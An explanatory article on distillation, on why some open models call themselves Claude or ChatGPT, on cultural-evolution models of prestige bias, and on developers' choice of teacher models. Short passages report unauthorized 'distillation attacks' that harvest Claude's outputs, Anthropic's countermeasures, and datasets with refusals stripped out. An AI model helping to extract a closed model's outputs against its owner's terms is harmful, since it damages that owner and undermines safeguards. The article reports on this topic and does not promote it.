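# Prestige-biased teacher choice in distillation, and why open models call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

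## How one language model is trained on another's answers

When asked who they are, some AI chat assistants name another company's product. In 2026 the survey *who do llms self identify as* asked 190 models short questions about their identity. One of the Kimi models, which are made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, answered "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic". Anthropic is an American competitor of Moonshot AI.

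A common explanation for such answers is distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distill someone else's, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of having done this to Claude without permission. The Kimi answer is consistent with the accusation but doesn't prove it, because the name "Claude" can get into a model's answers in other ways, which depend on how developers build an assistant.

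### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. According to the model card for *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of the training an earlier model had already received. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since the web is full of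 lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The simplest part is instruction tuning: the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers token by token, as in pre-training. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from people, another model or an automatic check. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training but changes the model's habits considerably. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models, unlike base models, settle on the topic of an open-ended answer before they produce its first token. The entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was also three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued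 text from elsewhere.

The system prompt comes last. It is text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation, and the user normally doesn't see it. It often contains the model's name, the date and some rules of conduct. The model conditions its predictions on this text, but its weights don't change.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation is older than chat assistants. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small, fast one. They observed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a many times smaller one to "carrot". Those ratios reflect how the network generalizes, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

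So the student trains on the teacher's probabilities as well as on the labels. A network computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which makes the small probabilities large enough to matter in training. Write $p_i^{(T)}$ for the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$, $q_i^{(T)}$ for the student's, and $y$ for the correct class. The loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is then a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

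$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + \lambda\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary loss for training on the correct labels, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they gave it considerably less weight. The gradients of the first term shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

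Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, the teacher, that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers raised one constant, its overall bias toward the answer "3", to the value that worked best on the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, which is an early sign that a student can pick up things that nobody deliberately put into its training examples.

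For a language model, the "classes" are the possible next tokens. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applies this to machine translation by summing the first term over every position in the sentence and every word in the vocabulary. The calculation requires the teacher's probability for every token at each position. A developer has these probabilities for its own models and for models it can download. A company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

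### Training on the teacher's text alone

Kim and Rush also proposed a form of distillation that needs only text. The developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, keeps what it writes, and trains the student on the result as though it were ordinary data. For an input $x$ and a teacher's answer $\hat{y}$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

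where $p$ is the student's probability and $\hat{y}_{<j}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before position $j$. The teacher's probabilities appear nowhere in it. This is the loss of instruction tuning, with a model's answer in the place where a person's answer would otherwise stand. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a well-known early student, in this way in 2023 on text from an OpenAI model.

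Training a student only on the teacher's text discards the teacher's probabilities, but in Kim and Rush's experiments from English into German, students trained this way did better than students that matched those probabilities word by word. Ideally, the student would learn from every sentence the teacher might have written, each weighted by its probability. Kim and Rush kept only one translation per input, which they admitted looked like a poor approximation. Between German and English, the translation they could find most easily held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

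Chat models usually produce answers by random sampling, and there the approximation has a firmer basis. Let $q(\cdot \mid x)$ be the teacher's distribution over whole answers. Averaged over many sampled answers, the text-only loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim q}\big[-\log p(\hat{y}\mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, which the student can't affect. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So with enough samples, training on text alone moves the student toward the teacher's full distribution, including how often the teacher apologizes, uses a numbered list, or declines a request. In practice the match is only partial, because the number of samples and the size of the student are limited.

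Text is also easier to share than probabilities. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) explains that matching probabilities during training requires running the teacher repeatedly alongside the student. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, describes the text-only method as generating a dataset and then training on it. Different people can do these two steps, months apart. A developer can train on ChatGPT conversations that users posted online, such as those in ShareGPT, without ever sending OpenAI a request.

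Sellers can partly control what their interfaces give out. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and this reasoning is valuable training text. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) linked the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. Final answers are harder to withhold because customers pay for them.

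### One training example

Suppose a developer sends a closed model the request "Why is the sky blue?" and gets back "Great question! Air scatters blue light more than red." The developer stores the request and the answer as a pair.

In training, the student first receives the request alone and has to predict the first token of the answer. Say it gives "Great" a probability of 0.02, because most of the answers in its earlier training went straight to the explanation. The loss at this position is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. The gradient with respect to the student's score for any token $k$ is

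$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = \hat{y}_j]$$

and training moves each score against its gradient. The score for "Great" therefore gets an upward push of 0.98, while every other token gets a downward push equal to the probability the student had given it. Then the student receives the request plus "Great", whatever it would have written itself, and has to predict "question". So it goes on to the end of the answer. After "Air scatters", the student may well give "blue" a probability of 0.9, having met the physics many times in pre-training. There the loss is only about 0.1, and so is the push.

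The probabilities here are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any example. The loss treats tokens that carry the explanation the same way as tokens that carry the teacher's style. Where the student already has the facts, training mostly changes its style. If the teacher's answer contained the words "I'm Claude", training would raise the probability of the token "Claude" as it would for any other token in the answer.

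Before training, developers can delete lines in which the teacher model introduces itself. They could also use search and replace to insert their own product's name, as a commenter pointed out under *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a 2026 study of Kimi and other models. It is therefore somewhat puzzling when a competitor's name survives, which is a reason to look for causes other than copied self-introductions.

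### Where a model's name comes from

When a user asks a model who it is, it assigns probabilities to the next token, as it does for any other text, rather than looking up a stored name. The name it gives (its self-identification) is the one those probabilities favour. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. The models got the family right, but not the version or the tier, such as small or large Claude. Giving them web access and letting them test their abilities in code barely helped. Most of the improvement came from models working out where their training data ended and inferring that they were released after that date. G. and Lindsey found that the post-trained models they tested could recognize text as their own, so a model can have some information about itself, but that ability doesn't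 tell it its name.

Pre-training text is one source of the name. According to *who do llms self identify as*, after ChatGPT appeared, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI made it, because the web's text about AI assistants described ChatGPT. Later text described many assistants, so the most likely name depended on context. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek, the name of a Chinese company's model, on another. Distillation is a strained explanation for this pair of answers, and a prediction that depends on the language of the question is a simpler one.

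Post-training examples can override the default answer a model learns from web text. Developers write identity data, which teaches a model its own name and maker, while text from a teacher model can introduce the teacher's name. Examples unrelated to identity can also affect the answer. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined models after narrow fine-tuning of a kind known to cause bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training data, such as fine-tuning on insecure code. Most of these models became less accurate about which company had developed them, and their descriptions of themselves became less consistent. A model can therefore also give a wrong name because later training has weakened its association with the right one.

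The system prompt is applied last, after training, and often determines which name a model gives. In the persona study, seven models received a one-line prompt assigning them an identity. In 29 of the 38 pairings of a model with an identity other than its own, the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time. Kimi's *Which Model Are You?* shows K2.5 in Moonshot AI's own chat service giving its correct name and attributing this to its instructions, and its visible reasoning quotes a line from them. With no system prompt, K2.5 has introduced itself as Claude. People who download the model are closer to having no system prompt, because Moonshot AI removed the default one on 29 January 2026, saying it might confuse users.

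The persona study draws on an idea that connects these sources: a model learns many characters from its training data, and the context selects which one is active. In idealized form,

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{context})\, P(\text{name} \mid c, \text{context})$$

where $c$ runs over the characters. Pre-training supplies most of the characters, post-training makes one of them the usual choice, and the system prompt shifts the odds within a single conversation. This is a way of thinking about the model and not a description of its circuitry, but it does suggest why a name can change while behaviour stays put, or the other way round.

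Researchers usually use "identity confusion" to mean a mismatch between the name a model gives and its official name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also applies the term to models that claim another model's abilities or cite its documentation. *who do llms self identify as* suggests that a mismatch is not always a mistake, because a model that infers "I am Claude" from a mass of Claude-like training text may have a partial claim to the name.

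Developers choosing a teacher model might test the candidates and take whichever produces the best student, or they might take the model that others already admire and use, which would resemble what researchers in cultural evolution call prestige bias. Either way, the choice matters because a student can inherit more than skill, including a tone, a set of refusals, and perhaps a name. The name is the easiest of these traits to check, but probably not the most important. If many developers use the same few teachers, their models may grow more alike, or different base models and later training may keep them distinct.

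## What theories of cultural evolution predict when learners copy the prestigious

The term "prestige bias" comes from the study of cultural evolution, which uses mathematics from population genetics to explain how skills, beliefs and habits spread when people copy one another. A demonstrator is someone whom others might copy, and a trait is anything they might pick up from that person. If people copied at random, a trait would become more or less common only by luck. But people copy selectively, and much of the theory is about how particular kinds of selectivity affect a whole population.

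### What a learner can go by

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) distinguished direct, frequency-dependent and indirect bias. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) illustrates them with ping-pong. A player who tries several paddle grips and keeps the one that works best shows direct bias. Frequency-dependent bias is a response to how common a grip is. If 60% of demonstrators use a grip and 80% of learners adopt it, the learners are conforming; if only 40% adopt it, they are anti-conforming. A learner with indirect bias judges the player rather than the grip, copying whoever scored more points on the assumption that the grip contributed to the score.

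Success bias and prestige bias are both indirect ways of choosing what to copy. Success-biased learners copy people who get good results. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, define prestige bias as a preference for learning from people to whom other learners already attend or defer. They warn that this technical term doesn't simply mean a preference for people of high status.

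Prestige bias and conformity both involve following others, but a conformist considers how many people have a trait, while a prestige-biased learner considers how many people follow a demonstrator. If nine players hold the paddle one way and a tenth, whom everybody watches, holds it another way, a conformist tends to copy the nine and a prestige-biased learner tends to copy the tenth.

### Prestige as a cheap sign of skill

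*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains why people who attract a following might be worth copying. Skill is often hard to judge. In hunting, for example, luck affects how much someone brings home. People who can identify the best hunters want to spend time near them, because it takes a while to learn what they do, so they offer respect and help in exchange for access. A newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can then see who receives this deference and start by copying that person. Henrich and Gil-White use "prestige" only for deference that people give freely. Deference won by force or threats is dominance, which need not reflect any skill worth learning.

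*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence, divides the signs of prestige into two kinds. First-order cues are features of the demonstrator, such as a job title, a degree from a famous university or a confident manner. Second-order cues are how other people behave towards the demonstrator, including how many of them watch, defer or copy. Learners can read a job title at a glance, but it may have little to do with the task, and anyone can act confident. A following is harder to fake and changes as people change their minds, but it is informative only if some of the followers judged the demonstrator for themselves.

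The evidence that prestige tracks skill in real societies is more mixed than the theory would suggest. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim, his strength with a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, another team found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. In *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, Henrich and Broesch (2011) compared Fijian villagers' opinions of who fished best with the weights of more than 1,700 fish, and the two correlated at 0.84. Villagers considered successful in one domain, such as fishing, were also more likely to be the people others would ask about another, such as yams. That may be sensible if the same people tend to be good at both, but it also lets a reputation carry over to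 subjects where nobody has checked it.

### Traits that come along with skill

A successful hunter may track well, make good bows, sleep soundly and wear a magic charm. A learner who can't tell which of these traits matter can copy them all, and will probably pick up the useful ones along with incidental ones such as the charm. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, Henrich and Gil-White expected people to do something like this and occasionally acquire useless or harmful habits as a result.

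*Model 4*, from a tutorial by the cultural-evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, simulates how such a trait spreads. Each of 10,000 agents has a useful trait (A) or its ordinary alternative (B), and separately has X or Y, which make no difference to anything. Agents with A get a 10% higher payoff. In each generation, new agents choose demonstrators in proportion to payoff and copy both of the demonstrator's traits. If $p$ is the share of agents with A and $s$ is the advantage, the share in the next generation is on average

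$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}$$

Mesoudi starts the model with A in only 1% of agents. About 95% of those agents also have X, compared with about 5% of everyone else. According to the formula, A reaches half the population after about 48 generations and then takes over almost completely. X rises with it, from about 6% of the population to about 95%, although it gives no advantage. When Mesoudi removes either this initial association or the advantage of A, X no longer spreads in this way.

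The agents in this simulation are success-biased. Incidental traits can spread without prestige if learners choose a person and then copy more than what made that person worth choosing. Prestige can make this worse, because a prestigious demonstrator may not be especially good.

Children also copy unnecessary actions, and not only from people with prestige. In an experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, children aged two to seven watched adults get stickers out of a puzzle box using a method that included some pointless steps. The children copied these steps about equally often whether bystanders had watched the adult or ignored her. Distillation is similarly indiscriminate, because the training loss treats a teacher's style and its knowledge alike.

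### Egozi and Ram's urn

Egozi and Ram turned prestige bias into a mathematical model in which followers attract more followers. There are $N$ demonstrators and $N$ copiers, and the copiers choose one after another, each picking a single demonstrator. Copier $i$ picks demonstrator $j$ with probability

$$P_i(j) = \frac{\alpha\beta_j + (1-\alpha)K_j}{\sum_m \left[\alpha\beta_m + (1-\alpha)K_m\right]}$$

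Here $\beta_j$ is how successful demonstrator $j$ appears to be, and $K_j$ is the number of copiers $j$ already has. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, copiers consider only apparent success, and as $\alpha$ falls towards 0, they rely more on whom earlier copiers chose.

The formula is easier to understand after dividing the top and bottom by $1-\alpha$. Write $a = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Since $i-1$ copiers have already chosen, the probability becomes

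$$P_i(j) = \frac{a\beta_j + K_j}{\sum_m a\beta_m + (i-1)}$$

This is the rule for a Pólya urn, a standard object in probability theory. The urn starts with $\alpha\beta_j$ balls of colour $j$, where each colour represents one demonstrator and fractions of a ball are allowed. Each copier draws a ball at random, copies the demonstrator of that colour, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. If $\alpha$ is small, the urn starts nearly empty, so the first few draws strongly affect all the later ones.

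One might expect this to favour the best demonstrators, who are more likely to get an early lead. On average it doesn't. Suppose that colour $j$ makes up a share $r$ of the $T$ balls now in the urn. The next draw adds a ball of that colour with probability $r$, so the expected number of such balls becomes $rT + r = r(T+1)$, out of $T+1$ in all. The expected share is still $r$. The same holds at every later draw, so before the process starts the last copier is exactly as likely to pick $j$ as the first. The expected number of copiers is therefore

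$$E[K_j] = N\,\frac{\beta_j}{\sum_m \beta_m}$$

and $\alpha$ has dropped out. (This assumes that $\alpha$ is the same for every demonstrator and that all copiers see success in the same way.) A demonstrator who looks twice as successful can expect twice as many copiers, however much the copiers care about prestige. This also separates prestige bias from conformity, which gives common traits an extra advantage on average.

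What prestige changes is the spread around the average. Take 100 equally good demonstrators and 100 copiers, with $\beta_j = 1$ for everyone. The urn starts with $100a$ balls. After the first copier has chosen someone, it holds $100a+1$ balls, and $a+1$ of them have that demonstrator's colour. So the chance that the second copier picks the same demonstrator is

$$\frac{a+1}{100a+1}$$

In a Pólya urn the order of the draws doesn't affect the probabilities, so this is also the probability for any other pair of copiers, such as the 40th and the 90th. The table gives this probability for three values of $\alpha$, along with two other quantities derived from the same urn.

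| Weight on success, $\alpha$ | Chance that two copiers share a demonstrator | Standard deviation of copiers per demonstrator | Demonstrators whom nobody copies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random copying here, as all look equally good) | 1% | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.4 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3.0 | 77 |

Before the draws begin, no demonstrator has an advantage, and the expected number of copiers for each is one in every row. But at $\alpha = 0.1$, about three-quarters of them end up with none, and a few end up with many. The winners succeed only because of luck in the early draws, since a demonstrator with a lead can expect to keep attracting copiers.

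### Why prestige acts like chance

Natural selection makes useful genes more common, whereas genetic drift changes how common a gene is through luck in who leaves offspring. Drift is stronger in small populations. Egozi and Ram found that success bias behaves like selection and prestige bias like drift.

To show this, they gave each demonstrator either a better or a worse trait. Let $x$ be the share of the population with the better one, $x'$ its share a generation later, and $s$ the proportion by which the worse trait falls short in apparent success. Then, approximately,

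$$E[x'-x] = s\,x(1-x), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x'-x) = \frac{x(1-x)}{N_e}, \qquad N_e = \alpha N + (1-\alpha)$$

Geneticists use the same two equations for a gene with advantage $s$ in a population of effective size $N_e$. The weight $\alpha$ appears only in $N_e$. With 100 people and $\alpha = 0.1$, the population drifts as though it had about 11 members, and the 9% in the table is 1/11.

The equations also give the chance that a new and better trait, starting from a share $x$, eventually spreads to everyone, which is called fixation:

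$$\pi(x) = \frac{1-e^{-2sN_e x}}{1-e^{-2sN_e}}$$

Egozi and Ram use a population of 1,000 and a trait that is better by half a percent. If one person starts with the trait and copiers look only at success, it has about a 1.0% chance of taking over. That chance falls to 0.16% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.11% at $\alpha = 0.01$. A trait with no advantage would have a 0.10% chance, so prestige bias this strong removes most of the benefit of being slightly better.

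When the better trait takes over, however, it does so in fewer generations, because people who already have followers attract more. This speed can matter if conditions keep changing. Egozi and Ram ran one set of simulations in which success favoured the new trait for 20 generations, then the old one for 80, in a repeating cycle. In these simulations, more weight on prestige made the new trait more likely to take over, since it sometimes reached everyone before conditions changed to favour the old one.

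Following the crowd may still be a good choice for the individual. Egozi and Ram also let each copier set its own $\alpha$ to get as close as possible to the best trait. The later a copier chose, the more weight it had to put on prestige to do this. The average error settled at 0.046, compared with more than 0.74 when everyone used the same fixed weight. The comparison somewhat favors the flexible copiers, because their best weights are calculated from the demonstrators' true traits, which a real learner wouldn't know. Still, it makes sense that later copiers can learn more from other people's choices than early ones can.

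### Famous for a title or for a following

Egozi and Ram's copiers respond to a second-order cue, the number of earlier copiers. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, simulated both first-order and second-order cues to see whether the difference matters. They gave each of 100 agents one of two equally useful traits and ran the simulation for 1,000 steps. At every step, each agent chose a demonstrator and copied its trait, and occasionally an agent's trait then flipped at random (a mutation). In the first-order version, ten agents had ten times the prestige of the other 90 throughout. In the second-order version, all agents started with equal prestige, and an agent's prestige was the number of times others had already chosen it.

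When mutation was rare (a 0.05% chance per step), one trait spread to nearly everyone in both versions, and the other occasionally replaced it. At a mutation rate of 1%, the traits fluctuated under first-order cues and neither became dominant. Under second-order cues, one trait still dominated most of the time, but the other often displaced it suddenly. When the bias was strong, more than 80% of the population could switch in a single step.

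Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to inequality in prestige. When ten agents are equally famous, each has limited influence, so a change in one of them has little effect. When prestige depends on follower counts, one or two agents tend to get far ahead of everyone else, and when one of those changes, most of the population changes too. They think a fixed but very unequal distribution of prestige would have a similar effect. They also acknowledge that their second-order version is too extreme, because nearly everyone ends up copying the same agent permanently.

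### Experiments on whom people copy

These models assume that learners care about prestige. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested when people do. They recruited 269 people for an online quiz of 100 two-choice questions on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. Participants played in groups of up to ten and could either answer a question themselves or choose "Ask Someone Else" to use another player's answer. A score above 85% earned a $20 bonus.

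In the first 40 questions, some groups could see the other players' scores when choosing whom to ask, while others saw only random ID numbers. For the last 60, participants chose which information to see. One option was always how often each player had been asked in the first round, which served as the measure of prestige. The other was either the ID numbers or the scores.

When scores were available, participants preferred to look at them. When scores were hidden but earlier choices had been based on them, participants looked at how often each player had been copied instead of at the ID numbers. In the groups where these counts reflected only choices among random numbers, there was no clear preference, although the estimate leaned towards the counts. So people seem to treat prestige as a substitute for evidence of success. Participants who looked at scores picked the top scorer 94.3% of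 the time, and those who looked at the counts picked the most-copied player 97.6% of the time.

Better information didn't reliably improve results. Groups that had seen scores averaged 69.7% and 69.5%, and those that hadn't averaged 66.9%, a difference that could be chance. Most participants rarely copied anyone. The three best players happened to be in groups that never saw scores, where their skill brought them little prestige, and other players copied them only two, three and five times.

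Brand and colleagues also ran a pilot study in Finland with a pattern-guessing game. When participants had to pay to see how successful others had been, they relied on prestige as much as when prestige was the only information they had. Of these experiments, this one may be closest to a developer's situation, because developers can train a student on every candidate teacher and compare the results, but doing so is expensive.

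The evidence is mixed. In a 2012 experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, which Jiménez and Mesoudi review, people designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other designs. They relied on how long others had looked at each design about as much as on the designs' scores, even though viewing times were unrelated to success. Participants saw scores only in the last of three rounds, so they may have got used to relying on viewing times. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, nevertheless summarize the research as showing that people use prestige only when it is reliable and direct evidence is missing. They cite one experiment for this, so "mainly" would be safer than "only".

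The effect of prestige also seems to be limited to the subject in which a person attracted attention. Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one of whom bystanders had watched for ten seconds. The odds that a child copied an adult's choices were 2.37 times as high if bystanders had watched her. In a second experiment, children copied an adult whom bystanders had watched handling objects when the task involved objects, but not when it involved food.

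### What to expect of AI developers

A developer choosing a teacher has the same kinds of evidence available. Training small students on several teachers' answers and keeping the best teacher is direct bias. Picking the model with the highest benchmark scores is success bias, and it is a shortcut too, because a model that answers well may not teach well. A company's famous name is a first-order cue, and the number of other developers who already use its model as a teacher is a second-order one. If developers behave like the learners in these theories, several things should follow:

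- Prestige should matter most where testing is expensive or the quality in question is hard to score, such as a pleasant tone.
- Choices should be more concentrated than the teachers' measured quality can explain, and developers who choose later should rely more on what earlier ones chose.
- Students should pick up incidental traits such as style, refusals and perhaps names.
- Models from different developers should grow more alike, partly in ways that are accidents of which teacher got an early lead.
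- If developers go by one another's choices more than by company names, a change of favourite teacher should be sudden.

Some of these predictions would also hold without prestige bias. Students would inherit incidental traits even if their developer had chosen the teacher purely on test results. Concentration on a few teachers is also weak evidence, because there are few leading models to choose from. With five equally good teachers, the urn model gives two developers a 20% chance of sharing one even if they ignore each other. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the chance is 33%, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 71%. If one teacher is better than the rest, success bias alone will raise the chance. *Model 4* includes a similar warning that quite different kinds of bias can produce the same curve as a trait spreads. The clearest sign of prestige bias would be a developer that kept using the popular teacher despite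 evidence that another one produced better students.

The comparison is also loose because learners in the theory choose whom to copy, whereas people at a company choose a student model's teacher, so any prestige bias is theirs. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models copy by rewriting one another's stories, but that is a different process from choosing a teacher.

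Developers can also mix teachers, whereas Egozi and Ram's copiers each pick one. Mixing may not prevent sameness, however. In Boyd and Richerson's original version, every learner adopts a weighted average of all the demonstrators, so learners who agree on the weights become identical after one generation. Mixing does change which kinds of trait can survive. A student may settle on a tone somewhere between its two teachers', but it can't blend the names Claude and ChatGPT in the same way.

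A developer can delete a teacher's refusals or self-introductions from the training data before the student learns from it, while a hunter's apprentice can't easily edit what the hunter does. Hitch-hiking depends on incidental traits being copied along with useful ones, and this filtering separates them, at least for traits that the developer notices and can find, and a name is much easier to search for than a habit of organizing an answer.

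Price and access may be the most serious complication. Henrich and Broesch expect learners to weigh a demonstrator's quality against how hard the demonstrator is to reach, and to settle for someone closer when the best are too hard to get to. A developer may likewise choose a teacher because it is cheap, because its weights are free to download, or because its owner's terms allow the use. If many developers face the same prices, many will choose the same teacher without being influenced by one another. Once people have published a large collection of one model's answers, the next developer can train on them for almost nothing, so being copied makes a teacher more likely to be copied again, as in the urn, whether or not anyone admires it.

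## Which models developers have chosen as teachers

Many developers publish how they trained a model, including which teacher model generated the answers and sometimes why they chose it. At least four things could explain the choice: success bias, prestige bias, price, and access, which includes permission to use the answers. These explanations are hard to separate in the earliest cases, because the chat models that were best, most famous and easiest to use in 2023 mostly came from OpenAI.

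### Alpaca

In early 2023, researchers at Stanford wanted a chat assistant that academics could study in detail. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that no easily accessible model was nearly as capable as closed models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Meta had just released a strong base model, LLaMA, to researchers. The Stanford group still needed a large set of requests with good answers, which it had to get on an academic budget.

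Using a method called Self-Instruct, the Stanford group gave text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 requests and answers written by people, and had it write more of both. The project's code page, *Stanford Alpaca*, lists several changes that made the original method simpler or cheaper. For instance, the teacher wrote 20 requests at a time and produced one example of each instead of two or three. The group got 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

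Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The researchers were surprised that such a small model did so well, but cautioned that the test was limited. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers, like text-davinci-003's, were usually shorter than ChatGPT's. This is an early example of an incidental trait, since nobody had set out to copy answer length.

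The Stanford group said it chose its teacher for its ability. Self-Instruct requires a strong existing model, and the group replaced the older OpenAI model used in the original experiments with text-davinci-003. But it reported no comparison with other teachers and left alternatives to text-davinci-003 for future work. ChatGPT, a relative of text-davinci-003, was already more famous, but OpenAI had begun selling API access to it only on 1 March, 12 days before the Alpaca post, which may explain why the group didn't use it.

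OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. They apparently didn't affect the Stanford group's choice of an OpenAI model as Alpaca's teacher, but did affect what people could do with Alpaca. The group limited it to academic research, which LLaMA's licence required anyway.

### Vicuna and ShareGPT

Seventeen days after Alpaca came out, students and professors from Berkeley and several other universities released Vicuna. They didn't have to pay a teacher for answers, because ChatGPT's users had already posted many conversations on ShareGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team collected about 70,000 of them, filtered out some inappropriate or poor ones, and trained LLaMA on the rest. The loss covered only ChatGPT's side of each conversation, so the student learned to write like the assistant rather than the user.

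Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna cost around $300. The team's cost comparison lists $500 for Alpaca's data but has no entry for Vicuna's. In the announcement, the team praised ChatGPT for "unprecedented levels of intelligence" and complained that OpenAI's secrecy about its training held back research. They also credited Alpaca as an inspiration. They reused Alpaca's training code but changed the teacher, which suggests that developers can copy a training recipe without copying its choice of teacher.

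The team had GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, score answers to 80 questions. Vicuna got 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. It beat Alpaca by 704 to 583. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and found GPT-4 a poor judge of mathematics and code. Another problem is that the teacher and the judge came from the same company. If GPT-4 gave higher scores to answers in ChatGPT's style, it would have overrated ChatGPT's students.

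In this case ChatGPT's popularity also made its answers cheap, so it is hard to tell whether price or prestige explains the choice. The Vicuna team later expanded its collection to about 125,000 conversations, and other people circulated copies of ShareGPT data, some with the refusals removed.

In March 2023, LMSYS also warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately.

### Teachers that permit copying

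A ban on competing products was less of a problem for a university than for a company. Databricks, an American software company, trained its first Dolly model on the Alpaca data and then found it couldn't offer the model for commercial use. For Dolly 2.0, in April 2023, it had more than 5,000 employees write about 15,000 requests and answers. This is one of the clearer cases of licence terms deciding the choice of teacher, since Databricks gave up one that was strong, famous and cheap.

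Microsoft had an easier time because it was a major investor in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. In June 2023 its researchers trained a model called Orca on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Although they knew GPT-4 was better, they used ChatGPT for most of the data, partly because it was cheaper and faster, and partly because they expected a small student to learn more easily from a weaker teacher first.

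In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers but shows users only a summary of the reasoning. Anyone who wanted complete reasoning to train on needed another teacher. Two months later, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). Berkeley's NovaSky group used it to generate about 17,000 training examples for Sky-T1, a model trained for under $450 and released in January 2025. The group said it chose QwQ because it was open and reasoned about as well as an early version of o1.

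On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a stronger open-weight reasoning model, under a licence that permits distillation. Two days later, the American startup Bespoke Labs published Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a dataset that followed Sky-T1's recipe but replaced QwQ with R1. The OpenThoughts project soon released 114,000 examples, also from R1. Later that year, NVIDIA published a collection of more than 30 million examples for training its own Llama-Nemotron models. NVIDIA used R1 for reasoning and several Qwen models for much of the rest, and it allowed other companies to use the data commercially.

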